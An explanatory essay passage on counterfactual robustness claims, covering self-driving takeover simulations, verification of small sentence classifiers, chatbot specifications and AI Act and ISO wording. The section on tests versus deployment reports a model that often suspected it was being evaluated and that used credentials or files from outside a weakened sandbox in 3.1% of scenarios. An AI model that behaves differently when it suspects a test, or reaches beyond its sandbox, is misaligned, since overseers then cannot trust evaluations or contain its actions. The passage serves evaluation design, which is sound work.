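Companies that test self-driving cars often put a safety driver behind the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers want to know whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not. Much of this claim is well defined, because the factual case is a recorded drive, the antecedent is that nobody took over at that moment, and the engineers still have the software that was driving.

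After the takeover, the recording is no more reliable than the edited alarm log, so a simulator has to supply what the car would have sensed and how other people would have acted.

These simulations can make up much of a safety record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles of automated driving by Waymo's self-driving cars around Phoenix, Arizona. Of these, 18 happened, and simulations predicted that the other 29 would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. About 62% of the total therefore depends on counterfactual claims.

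An example shows how much the behaviour of others can matter. A self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The self-driving car is about to brake hard for a plastic bag, but the safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the car behind never slows down in the recording. Suppose that without the takeover, the self-driving car would have slowed by 5 metres per second every second until it stopped, and that the car behind can brake equally hard.

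| What the car behind does in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded movement | Collision after 2.8 seconds, at a relative speed of 14 metres per second |
| Starts braking after 1.5 seconds | Collision at 5 metres per second |
| Starts braking after 1 second | No collision, with 5 metres to spare |

Every row uses the same software and recording, but the assumed reaction time determines whether the company adds a serious collision, a milder one or nothing to its count. The boundary between a collision and no collision is a reaction time of 1.33 seconds. Nobody can measure how quickly this driver would have reacted, because the driver had nothing to react to. A distribution of other drivers' reaction times would give a probability of collision, which is often the most that the evidence supports.

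Replaying the recording can also hide a crash. If another driver braked only because the safety driver sounded the horn, that driver still brakes in the simulation, even though nobody would have sounded the horn.

Driving simulators differ in whether other traffic reacts to the car under test. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out reactions, so the car and its surroundings don't affect each other, and it keeps simulations short. Large tests therefore need less computing, and over a few seconds the missing reactions may often be harmless. *Waymax* (Gulino, Fu and colleagues, 2023) can either replay recorded traffic or use simulated drivers that react. Gulino and colleagues found that a driving program trained against reacting drivers can adapt too closely to their behavior. Good results might then depend on simulated drivers being more predictable than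 real ones.

The specification also has to cover more than whether a collision occurs. If the car behind was following too closely, one analyst may blame its driver and another may blame the self-driving car for braking for a plastic bag. Schwall and colleagues reported that nearly all of the 47 events involved an error or a broken traffic rule by a human road user, but this does not establish whether the contact would have occurred. The specification has to apply to the whole car, as in the scene-based searches that Dreossi and colleagues describe, because a mistake in recognising the bag is harmless if the car brakes gently.

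### Language models and rewording

The usual robustness test for a language system is to reword the input and run the system again. For very small systems, verification can do better than testing a sample of rewordings. The safeNLP task in the 2026 verification competition contains two networks that classify sentences. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions.

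safeNLP makes variants of each relevant sentence by changing characters, changing words, or having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. Another model turns each variant into 30 numbers. The region is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants, and the network must give the right class everywhere in it. The competition used 1,080 such boxes, with 20 seconds for each.

This defines the region exactly, but only in terms of numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. As with other regions around sentences, most of the box may contain no sentences. The proof also starts only after a much larger language model has converted the sentence to numbers, so it guarantees nothing about that model or about whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning.

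A chatbot is harder to judge because many different answers can be good. Suppose a nurse asks it to "summarise this letter for the patient", and we want to know whether it would have done as well if asked to "explain this letter to the patient in two sentences". We shouldn't require the same output, since the second request is for something shorter. But if we only require a "good" output, the result depends on who judges it.

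A usable specification might require the answer to name every medicine with its correct dose and add no medical facts that aren't in the letter. Two people could check that and usually agree. Since the answers vary, they could check it over a stated number of runs. Making the specification checkable narrows the claim, though, because an answer could pass and still be too confusing for the patient to follow.

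*Agents* are language models that take actions such as sending emails or changing files. They also raise the difficulty described for driving. If an agent had sent a different email, it might have received a different reply, so a test that replays the original reply can mislead.

### The same behaviour in deployment as in a test

Safety tests of language models are usually used to support the claim that a model that behaved well in the test would also behave well in real use. If the model runs with the same software and settings in both cases, its probabilities for each response can differ only if the text it receives differs. A test might include an invented company name, a password left in an unusually convenient place, or a user with no history.

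There is evidence that models respond to such clues. In its November 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic recorded that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

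Whether a model is being tested or deployed is part of its input, even if no line of text states it. The claim that the model would have behaved the same way in deployment means that it would have done so if the signs of a test had been absent. Removing those signs changes the input, just as dimmer light or a higher reading would.

An overall test result may provide very little information about that change. In tests in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the model, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. If, purely for illustration, this figure and the 96% had come from the same 1,000 scenarios, there would be 31 lapses and 40 scenarios without suspicion. With the same 3.1% average, the lapse rate in those 40 scenarios could be anywhere from zero, if none of the lapses occurred there, to 78%, if all of them did.

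Reporting the two groups separately would remove that uncertainty but not settle the counterfactual. The 40 scenarios might have raised no suspicion because they were dull, and dull scenarios may offer little temptation to break the rules. A better experiment would run the same scenario with and without the clues, but this is difficult when a clue is also part of the task. For example, a password left in plain sight is both a sign of a test and the temptation being tested, so removing it changes the task.

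A test can be representative even if the model often suspects it is being tested. If the model raised that possibility just as often during real work, and in response to similar things, suspicion would create no difference between the settings. Testers therefore need to know the rate in deployment as well. Written suspicion is also an imperfect measure, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

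Records of real use avoid the artificial clues, but they cover only situations that have already occurred, which may not include the rare, high-stakes ones that safety tests imitate. Even a perfect record in one environment may fit several different predictions about another, as with the medical AI that chose between two treatments.

### How the AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2 word such claims

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses much looser wording than any of these tests. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, including those arising from interaction with people and other systems. The article suggests backup plans as one way to achieve this, which makes sense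 if the claim is about a whole system rather than a single network.

Article 15 doesn't list the errors to consider or specify what stays the same when one occurs. Article 13 comes closer to supplying an antecedent, because it requires the instructions for use to include the level of robustness the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For the bedside alarm, a provider could list "sensor drift", but a hospital would still need to know how much drift, and whether the provider assumed the patient's condition stayed the same.

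ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, is about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its wording is close to the region reading. One property it covers, *stability*, concerns how far a network's output stays the same while its inputs vary over a specified domain. The domain gives a claim a definite set of alternatives, which Article 15 lacks. But specifying the domain doesn't specify how the inputs came about, and a stable output can still be wrong, as with carried-over labels.
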